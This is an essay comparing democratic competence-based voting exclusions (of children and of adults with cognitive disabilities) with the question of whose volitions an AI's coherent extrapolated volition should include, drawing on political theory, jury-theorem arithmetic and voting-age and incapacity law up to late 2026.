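# Competence limits on voting and the choice of whose volitions an AI should extrapolate

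## What are competence exclusions, and what is an extrapolation base?

Every democracy keeps some citizens from voting because it judges that they could not vote well enough, a practice called competence-based exclusion. Children are by far the largest group excluded, and in many countries a court can also take the vote from an adult with a severe cognitive disability.

The term "extrapolation base" comes from a different literature, on what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should do. One answer is that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI would work out and combine in this way. Like the right to vote, it determines whose wishes go into decisions that others will have to live with. It is much less clear whether the same limits suit both.

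### The franchise and its limits

The franchise is the right to vote in public elections and, by extension, the set of people who hold it. Many people are excluded from it for reasons unrelated to ability. A tourist must obey the host country's traffic laws but has no say in them, and even a foreigner who has lived there for decades usually can't vote in national elections. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, interprets such cases as a forward-looking rule that gives the vote to people who intend to stay long term and show it by becoming citizens. Some states also take the vote from citizens who have moved abroad or are in prison. These exclusions depend on a person's tie to the country or on what the person has done, so they apply even to people who could clearly vote well, such as a foreign professor of constitutional law.

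Competence-based exclusion rests on that doubt. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) ends his case for political equality with a standard he calls full inclusion. The citizen body must contain everyone subject to the laws except transients and people proved incapable of caring for themselves. Transients are excluded because they lack a lasting tie, but the second exception is a judgement of competence. That judgement concerns people's ability to look after themselves rather than their understanding of politics.

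Dahl applies the standard's requirement of proof strictly to adults. He thinks the potential for abuse is so obvious that only an independent finding, through some kind of judicial process, should override the presumption that an adult can judge his or her own interests. Children are excluded without individual proof, because law and convention have set the presumption aside for them as a class. Competence-based exclusion can therefore work by an individual finding or by a blanket rule, and the blanket rule excludes far more people.

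The blanket rule uses age as a rough proxy for competence. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, notes that this leaves open which age is right, and whether it should be the same for parliamentary and local elections. If the voting age is 18, even a seventeen-year-old who knows the constitution by heart cannot vote. Theorists give several reasons for wanting voters to be competent, and these reasons do not all support the same conclusion.

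### Who decides who decides?

Suppose a country plans a referendum on whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote. It must first decide whether sixteen-year-olds can vote in that referendum. If it holds another referendum to settle this, it must first decide who can vote in that one, and so on. This is the democratic boundary problem. Every vote requires a group of voters, so the initial group cannot be chosen by vote.

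In practice, the problem comes up most often over territory. Arrhenius cites the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement for Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it by referendum, while the government in London spoke for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have called either of those gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and more democracy would not have settled their disagreement. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 paper did much to open the modern debate, concluded that democratic theory cannot itself resolve such disputes, and Dahl had come to much the same view.

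Arrhenius is less pessimistic because he separates democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal for judging methods. A method of counting votes has no serious flaw just because it cannot choose its own voters, since the ideal behind it may be able to choose them. The best-known proposal for how to choose them is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Dahl's 1970 version, that anyone affected by a government's decision should have a right to participate in that government.

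In his supporting example, the United States government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the open air, either over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would kill Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If existing national borders determine who can vote, nothing is democratically wrong with this decision.

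In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini lists two rivals to the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle gives a say to people subject to a decision's authority, and the affinity principle gives a say to people who share a nation, society or culture. She considers the all-affected and all-subjected principles the leading candidates.

The standard objection to the all-affected principle is that it requires a new electorate for every decision. Goodin avoids this by reading the principle very broadly. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so it would be circular to count only the people affected by the actual decision. Goodin counts everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. That is nearly everybody, so he accepts a single worldwide franchise. He argues that including a few people with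 no stake does little harm, because they will vote more or less at random and their votes will cancel out. This holds only if people vote purely on their interests, an assumption that he states openly but that is doubtful in many elections.

Even a worldwide franchise would leave out people who do not yet exist. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised" because they cannot vote before they exist. He responds that the principle covers affected *interests*, and that a guardian may act for those who cannot act themselves, as parents are supposed to do when they vote with their children in mind. *Defining the demos* disagrees, arguing that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can have the franchise, and some bearers of interests are not agents. On either view, a great many beings have a stake in decisions but cannot vote on them.

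### Extrapolated volition

Someone asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds no orange juice but sees some lemonade, guesses that the person would ask for lemonade if he could see the shelf, and brings that. This example comes from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The friend started with a rough model of the person's mind, added one fact, and inferred what the person would want if he knew it. That inferred want is called an extrapolated volition. The person's actual mind is the starting mind, and the changes made to the model are the idealisation.

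Here the idealisation amounted to one fact about a refrigerator. The Arbital entry describes three directions in which it could go much further:

- More knowledge, both of facts and of the likely results of one's choices.
- More consideration of arguments. A man set on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
- More reflectivity, which means knowing oneself better and, up to a point, having more self-control. A woman campaigns for a ban on green shoes and believes that goodwill moves her. Shown a full record of her own emotions, she would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and might think again.

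Self-control is the difficult item on this list because someone has to decide which parts of a person should control which other parts. The entry raises this question but does not answer it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who devised the scheme, saw early on that the method invites abuse. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defines the "distance" of an extrapolation as, roughly, how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The lemonade example involves a very short distance. At a long distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks only short distances are safe when humans extrapolate each other's wishes. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks we should accept the friend's decision. He would let the AI extrapolate further, but he would trust its distant results more as warnings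 than as instructions.

### From one volition to many

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating everybody's volition at once. In 2004 he described it, in terms he called poetic, as what humanity would want if people "knew more" and "thought faster", came closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer growing up in one another's company. The AI would act on this wish only where different people's wishes converge.

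Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind. The system would estimate what would happen if that mind gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty. It would also model how people influence one another as they grow. Then it would compare the results. Some would be too unpredictable to use, which Yudkowsky calls spread, and some would contradict themselves, which he calls muddle. Extrapolated volitions cohere when many of them strongly agree on something and there is no strong disagreement. Nearly everyone's extrapolated volition would presumably oppose an AI turning people into paperclips, so the system would prevent that. It would let people choose their own pizza toppings, since their volitions would probably not agree on those.

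This need not be a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10%. It also takes less agreement to rule something out than to make something particular happen. But none of this guarantees much to minorities. Yudkowsky concedes in the same essay that a coherent bloc of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to add a bill of rights to prevent this because, he argues, programmers who did so would be taking the decision away from humanity.

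The rule for combining volitions is also unsettled. The Arbital entry mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can use their limited influence on what matters most to them. According to a 2023 note in the entry, Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in one version, in which a randomly drawn delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would provide heaven, the expected value for an ordinary delegate is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The ordinary delegates would then do better to hand over the whole future in exchange for being spared. Depending on the rule, a very small group in the base can therefore have a very large effect on the outcome.

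In 2004, Yudkowsky presented CEV as his plan at the time, if the harder technical problems were solved. In his later Arbital entry, he reserves it for a project's second AI at the earliest, after a more limited one that carries out particular tasks. His reasons are that an open-ended mission is harder to make safe and that terms such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden. He argues for discussing CEV beforehand because people who disagree about nearly everything else might agree on it now, while nobody knows what it would produce.

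They would also have to agree on the base, which raises much the same boundary problem. Extrapolated volitions cannot settle who belongs in the base, because the base must be chosen before anything is extrapolated. Yudkowsky starts with all existing humans, whose combined volition could then add others. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry lists rival schemes, including counting every human who has ever lived and weighting people by their present influence, and says none of them is the obvious one to agree on. People disagree about whether children, people with cognitive disabilities, future generations or non-human animals belong in the base.

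### Voting and being modelled

A voter has to find out what the election is about, weigh the candidates with whatever knowledge and patience she has, decide, and mark a ballot that officials can count. Goodin's guardians take over this work, and they must find out what is good for the child or the heir and then act on it faithfully.

A member of an extrapolation base does nothing itself, but counts in a decision through a model of its wishes. This is modelled inclusion. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and could not say how anyone should build one. Fred still has wishes that bear on the matter, since he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips. The system can count those wishes without Fred learning what a paperclip is, or even that there is a decision to be made. Modelled inclusion also differs from guardianship,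 because a guardian may simply judge what would be good for the ward, while the model is supposed to start from Fred's own mind.

Competence still matters in CEV. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea at present because people's decisions match their volitions so poorly, and he expects direct votes to replace CEV once people are wise enough. His argument is about the competence of all humans. CEV includes people whom electoral law would exclude for poor judgement, and corrects that judgement in its model of them.

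If that is possible, a six-year-old does not need to read a manifesto or understand what a parliament is for her wishes to count. What, if anything, could still justify leaving her out? And is there anything a mind must already contain before anyone can extrapolate its wishes?

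## Why do democracies exclude people for lack of competence?

Theorists and courts give five main reasons for not letting six-year-olds vote, some of which also apply to adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Each reason depends on a claim about what a voter does or will one day be able to do. The claims need to be stated separately because people whom an AI only models do none of these things.

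### Bad votes harm other people

John Stuart Mill saw the vote as power over others, held in trust. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he compared the voter to a juryman, whose verdict should have nothing to do with his personal wishes. He wanted everyone registering to vote to copy out an English sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, builds on the same comparison. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, one believed bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted the man for being a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant were guilty. Brennan infers a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made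 by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Governments make decisions with these effects all the time, and voters choose governments. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that adults should have to show competence before they vote. He calls this kind of rule epistocracy, and he points out that every democracy is already weakly epistocratic because it excludes children.

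This reason assumes that voting imposes something on others and that a voter can do it carelessly. The wrong is a kind of negligence. In another of Brennan's examples, a doctor consults a witchdoctor, who reads the name of a drug in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

A single vote in an electorate of millions imposes very little on others, but Brennan argues that giving someone even a tiny share of power over fellow citizens needs a justification. Mráz (2016), in *Competence and Equality*, rejects Brennan's argument for a different reason, which is that a right against incompetent rule does not give anyone a right to competent voters. Voting is certainly different from ruling. A jury delivers the verdict itself, while an electorate chooses politicians, who then govern with the help of officials and subject to review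 by courts.

It is also unclear how much damage less competent voters do. Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, appeals to the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and are on average more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Cook infers that adding less competent voters improves the outcome as long as average competence stays better than chance.

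Adding voters who choose at random makes a majority only slightly less likely to be right. Suppose that 10,000 adults each have a 51% chance of picking the better of two candidates. The majority will be right about 97.7% of the time. If 1,000 children join them and choose at random, this falls to about 97.2%. If the children are each right 50.5% of the time, the majority is right about as often as it was with the adults alone, and the children improve the result only if they do better than that.

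Children who all made the same mistake could change an election result. The House of Lords Library found that 16- and 17-year-olds outnumbered the winning margin in 120 constituencies in the United Kingdom's 2024 general election, though they could have decided those seats only by turning out and voting largely the same way.

### Votes that really belong to someone else

Democracies exclude some people partly because someone else could control their votes. A five-year-old would probably vote as her father told her to, giving him two votes and his childless neighbour one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended property qualifications on similar grounds, writing that the very poor were generally thought to have no will of their own. Democracies no longer accept this argument about labourers or wives, but they still apply it to children and some disabled adults.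 Disability Justice's *The Right to Vote* (2026) lists the fear of manipulation among the reasons American states give for their incapacity rules.

Mráz bases the argument on political equality rather than on the quality of decisions. If somebody cannot form an independent judgement, her vote expresses another person's will, and equal votes no longer give people equal power. Voters therefore need to judge independently but do not need to be well informed, so a knowledgeable voter who always obeyed her brother would fail the test.

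Mráz argues for a fairly permissive standard of how independently voters must form their judgements, one that allows for the social setting in which people form them. Mráz describes Chris, who is 37 and whose doctors put most of his cognitive skills at the level of an 11-year-old's. Chris likes some politicians and dislikes others, and he wishes his parents could work less. His parents explain to him that one of the candidates is promising more or less that. They have connected his wish to a candidate for him, but most people get the same kind of help from newspapers and party leaflets. Chris might well meet Mráz's standard.

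*Why Children Should be Allowed to Vote* plays down the danger that parents would manipulate their children's votes. It argues that few very young children would vote, and that different parents would push them towards different candidates, so the manipulated votes would largely cancel out. This may be right about who wins, but it doesn't answer the complaint about equality. A father who controls four extra votes has more power than his neighbour, even if another father's votes across town cancel out his.

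A better reply comes from *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship*, by the National Disability Rights Network in the United States. It accepts that states may protect elections from undue influence, but argues that the protections should apply equally to everyone. A secret ballot and a law against intimidation protect a frightened spouse as well as a person with dementia. They can't do much for someone who sincerely adopts the last speaker's opinion, but plenty of people with no disability vote that way too.

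### The burden on the voter

One argument for excluding children from voting, which Cook finds in the work of Ludvig Beckman and Tamar Schapiro, is that it protects them. On this view, holding people responsible for their choices harms them if they are incapable of responsibility. If a ten-year-old helped to elect a government that then started a war, she would share responsibility for the war before she was ready to answer for it. The argument's premise about agency is that a voter helps to bring about the result, and so can deserve some of the credit or blame.

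Voters are held to account for very little, since the ballot is secret and no court punishes anyone for choosing badly. The law places much heavier burdens on children, who can face criminal charges in England from the age of ten. Merry and Schinkel (2016), in *Voting Rights for Older Children and Civic Education*, cite the philosopher David Archard, who finds it inconsistent to hold an age group responsible under the law but call it too immature to play any part in shaping that law. They add that criminal courts nearly always consider a child's age when deciding punishment, whereas electoral law makes no exception for a particularly able child.

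A country can also give children the right to vote without requiring them to use it, so that those who find the responsibility too much can abstain. Ecuador, Brazil and Argentina require adults to vote but make voting optional for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Firstpost's *UK wants to lower voting age to 16*.

### Franchise capacity

In *Democracy and Disenfranchisement* (2014), the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argues for giving the vote to everyone with "franchise capacity", the ability to experience the benefits of having the vote and the harms of being without it. A teenager can feel insulted at being left out, and an adult with Down's syndrome may be proud of voting. A newborn can experience neither the benefits nor the harms, so on this view denying it the vote does not wrong it.

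López-Guerra's requirement, franchise capacity, is a much lower bar than Brennan's. It assumes little about a voter's agency. She must be able to get something out of being a voter, but she need not choose well, and a badly informed voter can enjoy having a vote as much as a professor does. López-Guerra considers both age and mental condition imperfect signs of this capacity, and he thinks abolishing age requirements would best serve justice.

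*Why Children Should be Allowed to Vote* argues instead for a test that ignores benefit. It defines "voting capability" as the ability to autonomously express a preference for one political option over another. The paper gives the example of Ritzy Meckler, a springer spaniel who was once on the electoral register in St. Louis. Even if Ritzy had marked a ballot with her own paw, it would not have been a vote, because she could not have chosen between the candidates. The paper accepts that the two tests might pick out the same people in practice.

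Lacking franchise capacity means at most that a person has no complaint about being excluded. It doesn't give anyone else a reason to exclude them. Mráz makes a similar point against Thomas Christiano, who bases the right to vote on interests that only people capable of moral judgement have. Mráz argues that such an account can show that democracies may exclude people who lack this capability, but not that they must.

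Voting can also benefit voters without their noticing, because politicians look after groups that vote. Beckman (2018), in *Children and the right to vote*, observes that society tends to treat children as future adults and disregard what they want now, and that the median voter in many rich countries is getting older. If small children counted at elections, they might get better nurseries without knowing why. López-Guerra's definition refers to what a person can *experience*, and it is not obvious whether a better nursery qualifies.

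### An exclusion that ends

Harry Brighouse, Marc Fleurbaey and Matthew Clayton, whom Cook cites, all give weight to the fact that children are denied the vote only temporarily, while a country that excludes women excludes them for life. If everyone lacks the vote until 18 and has it from then on, nobody has less than anyone else over a whole life. Here the claim about agency is that the child will later become a person who can vote.

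Some children will never vote, because they die before they are 18 or have disabilities that will keep them below any threshold of competence for life. The rest don't all wait equally long. In a country with elections every five years, someone who turns 18 the day after polling day will be nearly 23 before she can vote. In the meantime the government may do things to her that no later vote can undo, such as closing her school.

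A more serious problem is that the argument would equally justify excluding people in their forties, since everybody who lives long enough passes through that decade too. The fact that childhood is temporary may make it less unfair to exclude children if there is already some other reason for excluding them, but it can't itself be the reason.

### The double standard

*Why Children Should be Allowed to Vote* reports that, in a study of 60 representative democracies cited by López-Guerra, 94% excluded children from voting, 76% excluded felons, and none excluded adults for political ignorance.

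The paper turns this into a test of whether a reason for excluding a group is sincere. A characteristic justifies excluding a group only if the members have it because they belong to the group, no group with the vote shares it, and it is relevant to voting. Ignorance and dependence are both relevant, but many adults are ignorant, and some vote as their spouse or preacher tells them. So neither justifies excluding a 16-year-old. They are better reasons for excluding a two-year-old, who cannot choose between two laws at all, as the paper accepts.

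*Is child disenfranchisement justified?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through different arguments. It finds most of the usual arguments for excluding children either inconsistent, because people apply them only to children, or incompatible with equality. It argues that only political incompetence might be a valid ground, and that an age limit is not a justified way of applying it.

But testing adults, as Brennan proposes, would also end the double standard. The objection therefore needs a further reason to extend the vote rather than restrict it. For many theorists that reason is historical. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting until the reforms of the 1960s, and that history makes these theorists reluctant to give officials another test. Defenders of the age limit appeal to the same history.

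### An age limit or a test?

Most defenders of a minimum voting age, including Beckman, concede that it excludes some competent minors. They treat age as a proxy for political maturity, and Cook explains why they think it is the least bad one. Age is easy to check, and a prejudiced official can't grade it unfairly. It also spares people the humiliation of failing a test. The exclusion ends automatically, and the rule is clear to everyone.

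Cook replies that "political maturity" is a poor thing to measure by proxy. Any definition would favour somebody's idea of good moral and political judgement, and the people it ranked lower could reasonably reject it. He borrows the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority over others. Maturity is also vague. If a person of 18 is mature, then so is a person one day younger, and repeating that step eventually leads to the conclusion that a one-year-old is mature.

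Clayton tries to answer the second point with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each notch earns him $10,000 and adds more pain, but too little to feel. Every turn seems worth it, yet he ends up rich and in agony. He should therefore choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, and Clayton thinks a country should set a voting age in the same way. Cook objects that maturity, unlike money, doesn't come in definite amounts, so the puzzle can't arise for it.

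Cook's objection seems weak. Countries set speed limits even though no one knows the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. The vagueness of maturity is likewise a reason to set the voting age somewhere in the doubtful range, whether at 16 or at 18, rather than to have no voting age.

Cook's own proposal is to make registering and voting the test. An applicant of any age would have to turn up voluntarily and register in private. She would give her name, address and date of birth, then read and sign a simple statement agreeing to the rules of the ballot. Later she would vote alone in a booth. Cook thinks this tests for literacy and minimal independence, which are modest enough requirements for everyone to accept. Many seven-year-olds could pass. He sees this as an advantage because he thinks children learn to be citizens by voting in real elections, and that a school council is not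 an adequate substitute. The test closely resembles the one Mill wanted registrars to give. The main difference is that Cook would permit it only where everyone has had a fair chance to learn to read, whereas Mill thought that people whom society had failed to teach should bear the hardship.

Merry and Schinkel doubt that the test measures independence. A child who walks into the booth alone may still vote as her mother told her to, as Cook admits. They also cite Archard's objections to competence tests in general: they cost a lot, people would have to resit them, officials could abuse them, and the questions would be endlessly controversial. They prefer a lower age limit of around 14 to 16. Their standard of competence is Archard's "minimal rationality", the ability to tell parties, candidates and policies apart and choose between them on relevant grounds.

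Another objection to Cook's test is that it would take the vote away from adults who never learned to read. India puts party symbols on its ballots so that people who can't read can vote, and it seems unlikely that excluding them would improve Indian democracy.

### How well do the limits track competence?

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity (the abilities behind logical thinking) separately from psychosocial maturity (roughly, the ability to restrain oneself when something is exciting, upsetting or risky). Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did not until after 18. The researchers suggest different legal ages for different purposes, depending on which ability matters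 more.

Voting seems to depend on the ability that matures earlier, because a campaign lasts for weeks and nobody has to decide in the heat of the moment. However, the study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up, and its tasks were not about politics.

Austria provides more direct evidence, because it lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. In *Voting at 16*, Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012) used a survey of about 800 Austrians from before the 2009 European Parliament election, with extra interviews among the young. They judged the quality of a choice by how close a person's political position was to that of the party he or she meant to vote for. The choices of 16- and 17-year-olds matched their views about as well as older people's did. They were less inclined to vote, but a lack of ability or motivation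 did not explain it. The measure is sensible but generous, because people with foolish beliefs can still score well by voting for a party that shares them.

Results were less encouraging in Norway, where some municipalities let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in the 2011 local elections as a trial. Johannes Bergh's *Does Voting Rights Affect the Political Maturity of 16- and 17-Year-Olds?* (2013) found that they were less politically mature than people over 18 and that having the vote made no difference to this. But Merry and Schinkel cite US research by Daniel Hart and Robert Atkins that found 16- and 17-year-olds generally indistinguishable from 18-year-olds in their capacity to vote responsibly. Merry and Schinkel also answer the popular argument that brain scans show 16-year-olds are too immature to vote. They point out that brains keep maturing into the mid-twenties, so the argument applies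 equally to 18-year-olds.

The evidence suggests that a voting age of 18 excludes many 16- and 17-year-olds who would vote about as well as the youngest registered voters, though it does not show that they are as good at voting as 40-year-olds. We can learn almost nothing from these studies about ten-year-olds, since no country has let them vote.

In 2001, in *Doe v. Rowe*, a federal court in Maine struck down the state's ban on voting by people under guardianship for mental illness. The court accepted a standard based on whether a person understands the nature and effect of voting and can make a choice. *The Capacity to Vote of Persons with Alzheimer's Disease*, by Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish (2005), turned that standard into a short interview. It is the best-known study of voting competence in adults with cognitive disabilities, though it is small. The interviewer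 asks the person to imagine an election for state governor, then asks what people will do that day to pick the next governor and how it will be decided who has won. The person then hears about two candidates and chooses one.

Researchers interviewed 33 patients with Alzheimer's disease that ranged from very mild to severe. Those with very mild or mild disease mostly understood enough to vote, and those with severe disease mostly did not. Patients with moderate disease varied so much that each would have to be assessed individually. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is therefore a poor guide to whether someone understands enough to vote, while a diagnosis of severe disease is a much better one. With only 33 patients, though, the study is weak evidence of exactly how advanced the disease must be before people lose that understanding.

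### Voting ages in late 2026

When Beckman wrote in 2018, every European democracy let 18-year-olds vote, but none had done so sixty years earlier. About 90% of countries and territories still set the voting age at 18 or higher, according to UNICEF (cited in Michigan Public 2025). JRRT (2025), a briefing paper from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, lists Austria, Brazil, Argentina, Ecuador and Nicaragua as countries where 16-year-olds can vote in all elections, and Scotland, Wales and some German states as places where they can vote in some. In European Parliament elections, the voting age is 16 in Austria, Belgium, Germany and Malta, and 17 in Greece, according to NewsX's *UK to Lower Voting Age to 16*.

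The UK government introduced the Representation of the People Bill on 12 February 2026 (Full Fact, *Is the government delivering on its pledge to give 16 and 17-year-olds*, 2026). The bill would set the voting age at 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Votes at 16*, 2026). The House of Commons passed it in early September. The House of Lords debated it on 14 September and sent it to the next stage (The Cambridge Town Owl, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). In late 2026 it was still before the Lords.

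Proposed amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) include one to keep the voting age at 18 for the House of Commons and one to try 17. Another would require a referendum on changing the voting age and let a government minister decide who could vote in it. This is a clear example of the boundary problem, the problem of deciding who gets to decide who can vote.

Competence plays a surprisingly small part in the argument over votes at 16. The government says that its decisions will affect young people for their whole lives, which is close to the all-affected principle. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* quotes two Conservative peers who suspect Labour of seeking an electoral advantage, and a Labour peer who answers that the plan was in the party's manifesto. The Conservative front bench does not intend to oppose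 the change. Ability does come up in UK Parliament's *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*, which would set up a review of, among other things, how far the new voters can understand how to vote and how officials will count their votes.

### Mental incapacity in the courts

In the United States, each state sets its own rule. All but a handful explicitly exclude some people for mental incapacity, according to *Disenfranchisement Creep* (2026), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*. *Defining and Assessing Capacity to Vote* (2007) argues that the law should focus on expanding access and assistance and keep any incapacity limit narrow.

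European courts have moved away from blanket bans. Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression, could not vote in the 2006 parliamentary election because he was under partial guardianship, and the Hungarian constitution at that time took the vote from everyone under guardianship. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*, decided on 20 May 2010, the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to free elections. The court accepted that a state may try to ensure that only people who can assess the consequences of their decisions take part in public affairs. But it rejected an automatic ban that covered about 0.75% of Hungarians of voting age without any judge considering their individual cases.

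In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark*, decided on 2 February 2021, the European court by contrast found no violation. Danish courts had removed the two applicants' legal capacity, chiefly to protect their finances, and the applicants automatically lost the vote in parliamentary elections as a result. Danish judges had examined each person's situation and would have used a milder measure if one had been enough. The rule affected only about 0.046% of people of voting age, and Denmark had already narrowed it. Yet no Danish judge had asked whether either applicant could vote. This is a rather weak form of individual assessment, because a person who manages money badly may still have clear views about a government.

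German law barred about 81,000 people from voting because they had a court-appointed custodian for all their affairs. On 29 January 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court held this unconstitutional, because whether someone had a full custodian depended partly on luck. A person with severe dementia lost the vote, for example, unless someone such as a daughter held a power of attorney, which made a custodian unnecessary. The court left room for excluding people who cannot take sufficient part in political communication, if the law identified them properly. Parliament instead repealed the exclusion later that year. In the same ruling, the court struck down a voting ban on offenders who were held in psychiatric hospitals because they were not criminally responsible.

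The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than any of these courts. After the *Kiss* judgment, Hungary replaced its automatic ban with case-by-case decisions by judges. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), the committee held that this was still discrimination, because a state may not take away a person's vote on the basis of a disability, even after an individual assessment. The committee and the European court therefore disagree about whether a state may make an adult's right to vote depend on competence. British law is closer to the committee's view. Since 2006, a lack of mental capacity has not barred anyone in the United Kingdom from voting, though the voter, not a carer, must make the choice.

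## Which of these reasons survive when people are only modelled?

If an AI only models a six-year-old, she doesn't cast a ballot, so she can't vote carelessly or be told how to vote. Much of the case for excluding her seems to disappear, but some of it reappears elsewhere.

### Worse voters, better decisions

The argument that bad votes harm other people depends on less competent voters making decisions worse. For questions with a right answer, we can check this using the Condorcet jury theorem. If three people vote independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is better than any of them would do alone. If two more people join who are each right with probability 0.4, the figure falls to 0.539, which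 is worse than any of the original three would do alone.

Suppose that an AI idealises all five people before it counts them, and that each model reaches the right answer with probability 0.9. A majority of the first three is then right with probability 0.972, and a majority of all five with probability 0.991. Including the other two people, which lowered the group's accuracy before, now raises it. *More, better or different?* (2024) studies the trade-off between enlarging a group and making its members more competent. An AI that could idealise everybody would not face that trade-off, and would have no reason based on accuracy to leave anyone out.

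The example assumes that idealisation brings everyone to the same level. Suppose instead that the AI raises the first three to 0.9 but the other two only to 0.6, perhaps because it understands their minds less well. Adding the two then lowers the majority's chance of being right from 0.972 to 0.943, even though they are now as competent as the first three were originally. The two would have to reach 0.75 to avoid lowering it, whereas about 0.55 would have been enough when the first three were at 0.6. Improving some members more than others can therefore create a new reason to exclude the others.

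*The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) gives a more extreme case. Two members of a group of three are always right and the third is right half the time, so the majority is never wrong. Adding a fourth member who is right with probability 0.9, which is above the group's average, lowers the group's accuracy to 0.975 because ties become possible. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that some committees have a best size beyond which new members make them worse, for similar reasons.

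But these groups are small. In a base of billions whose members judged independently and were usually right, the majority would be almost certain to be right with or without the weaker members. Feld and Grofman also mention the remedy of giving more competent people more weight. Electoral officials can't do this well because they don't know how competent each voter is. An AI that modelled everybody might know, and with the right weights an extra member could never make the decision less accurate, since the AI could give that member a weight of zero.

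But giving a person's volition a weight of zero amounts to excluding that person. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He adds that the wisest people alive may not be wise enough for the job, and asks why the AI shouldn't extrapolate everyone if it has to extrapolate the wisest further anyway.

### Shared mistakes and missing answers

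The jury theorem also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why a secret ballot doesn't guarantee this. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about the question, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Extrapolation would make people's errors more correlated, because a single AI would model everybody with the same procedure and give every model the same facts. If there is a 5% chance that the procedure has a flaw that leads every model to the wrong answer, the majority will be right at most 95% of the time, however many people the AI models. CEV also models how people would influence one another as they grew up together, so Yudkowsky doesn't intend the volitions to be independent.

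Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding people. They are a poor reason for leaving out anyone in particular, because a flaw in the procedure would affect a model of a professor as much as a model of a child. The AI would even have some reason to include people whose minds are unlike the rest, since they may be less likely to share the error.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires a right answer that does not depend on how the group decides. Some questions have one. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A crowd might be good at guessing where the diamond is. But an AI that already knows would add the answer to its models of Fred and everyone else, so it would have no reason to take a vote.

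That leaves questions about what to value. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of morality for people to discover, and expects that they will have to decide such questions themselves. If he is right, the volitions in the base help determine the answer, so leaving people out changes it. Suppose five friends want a restaurant that suits all of them. Ignoring the two who like fish won't help the other three find it, and they will end up at one that suits only themselves.

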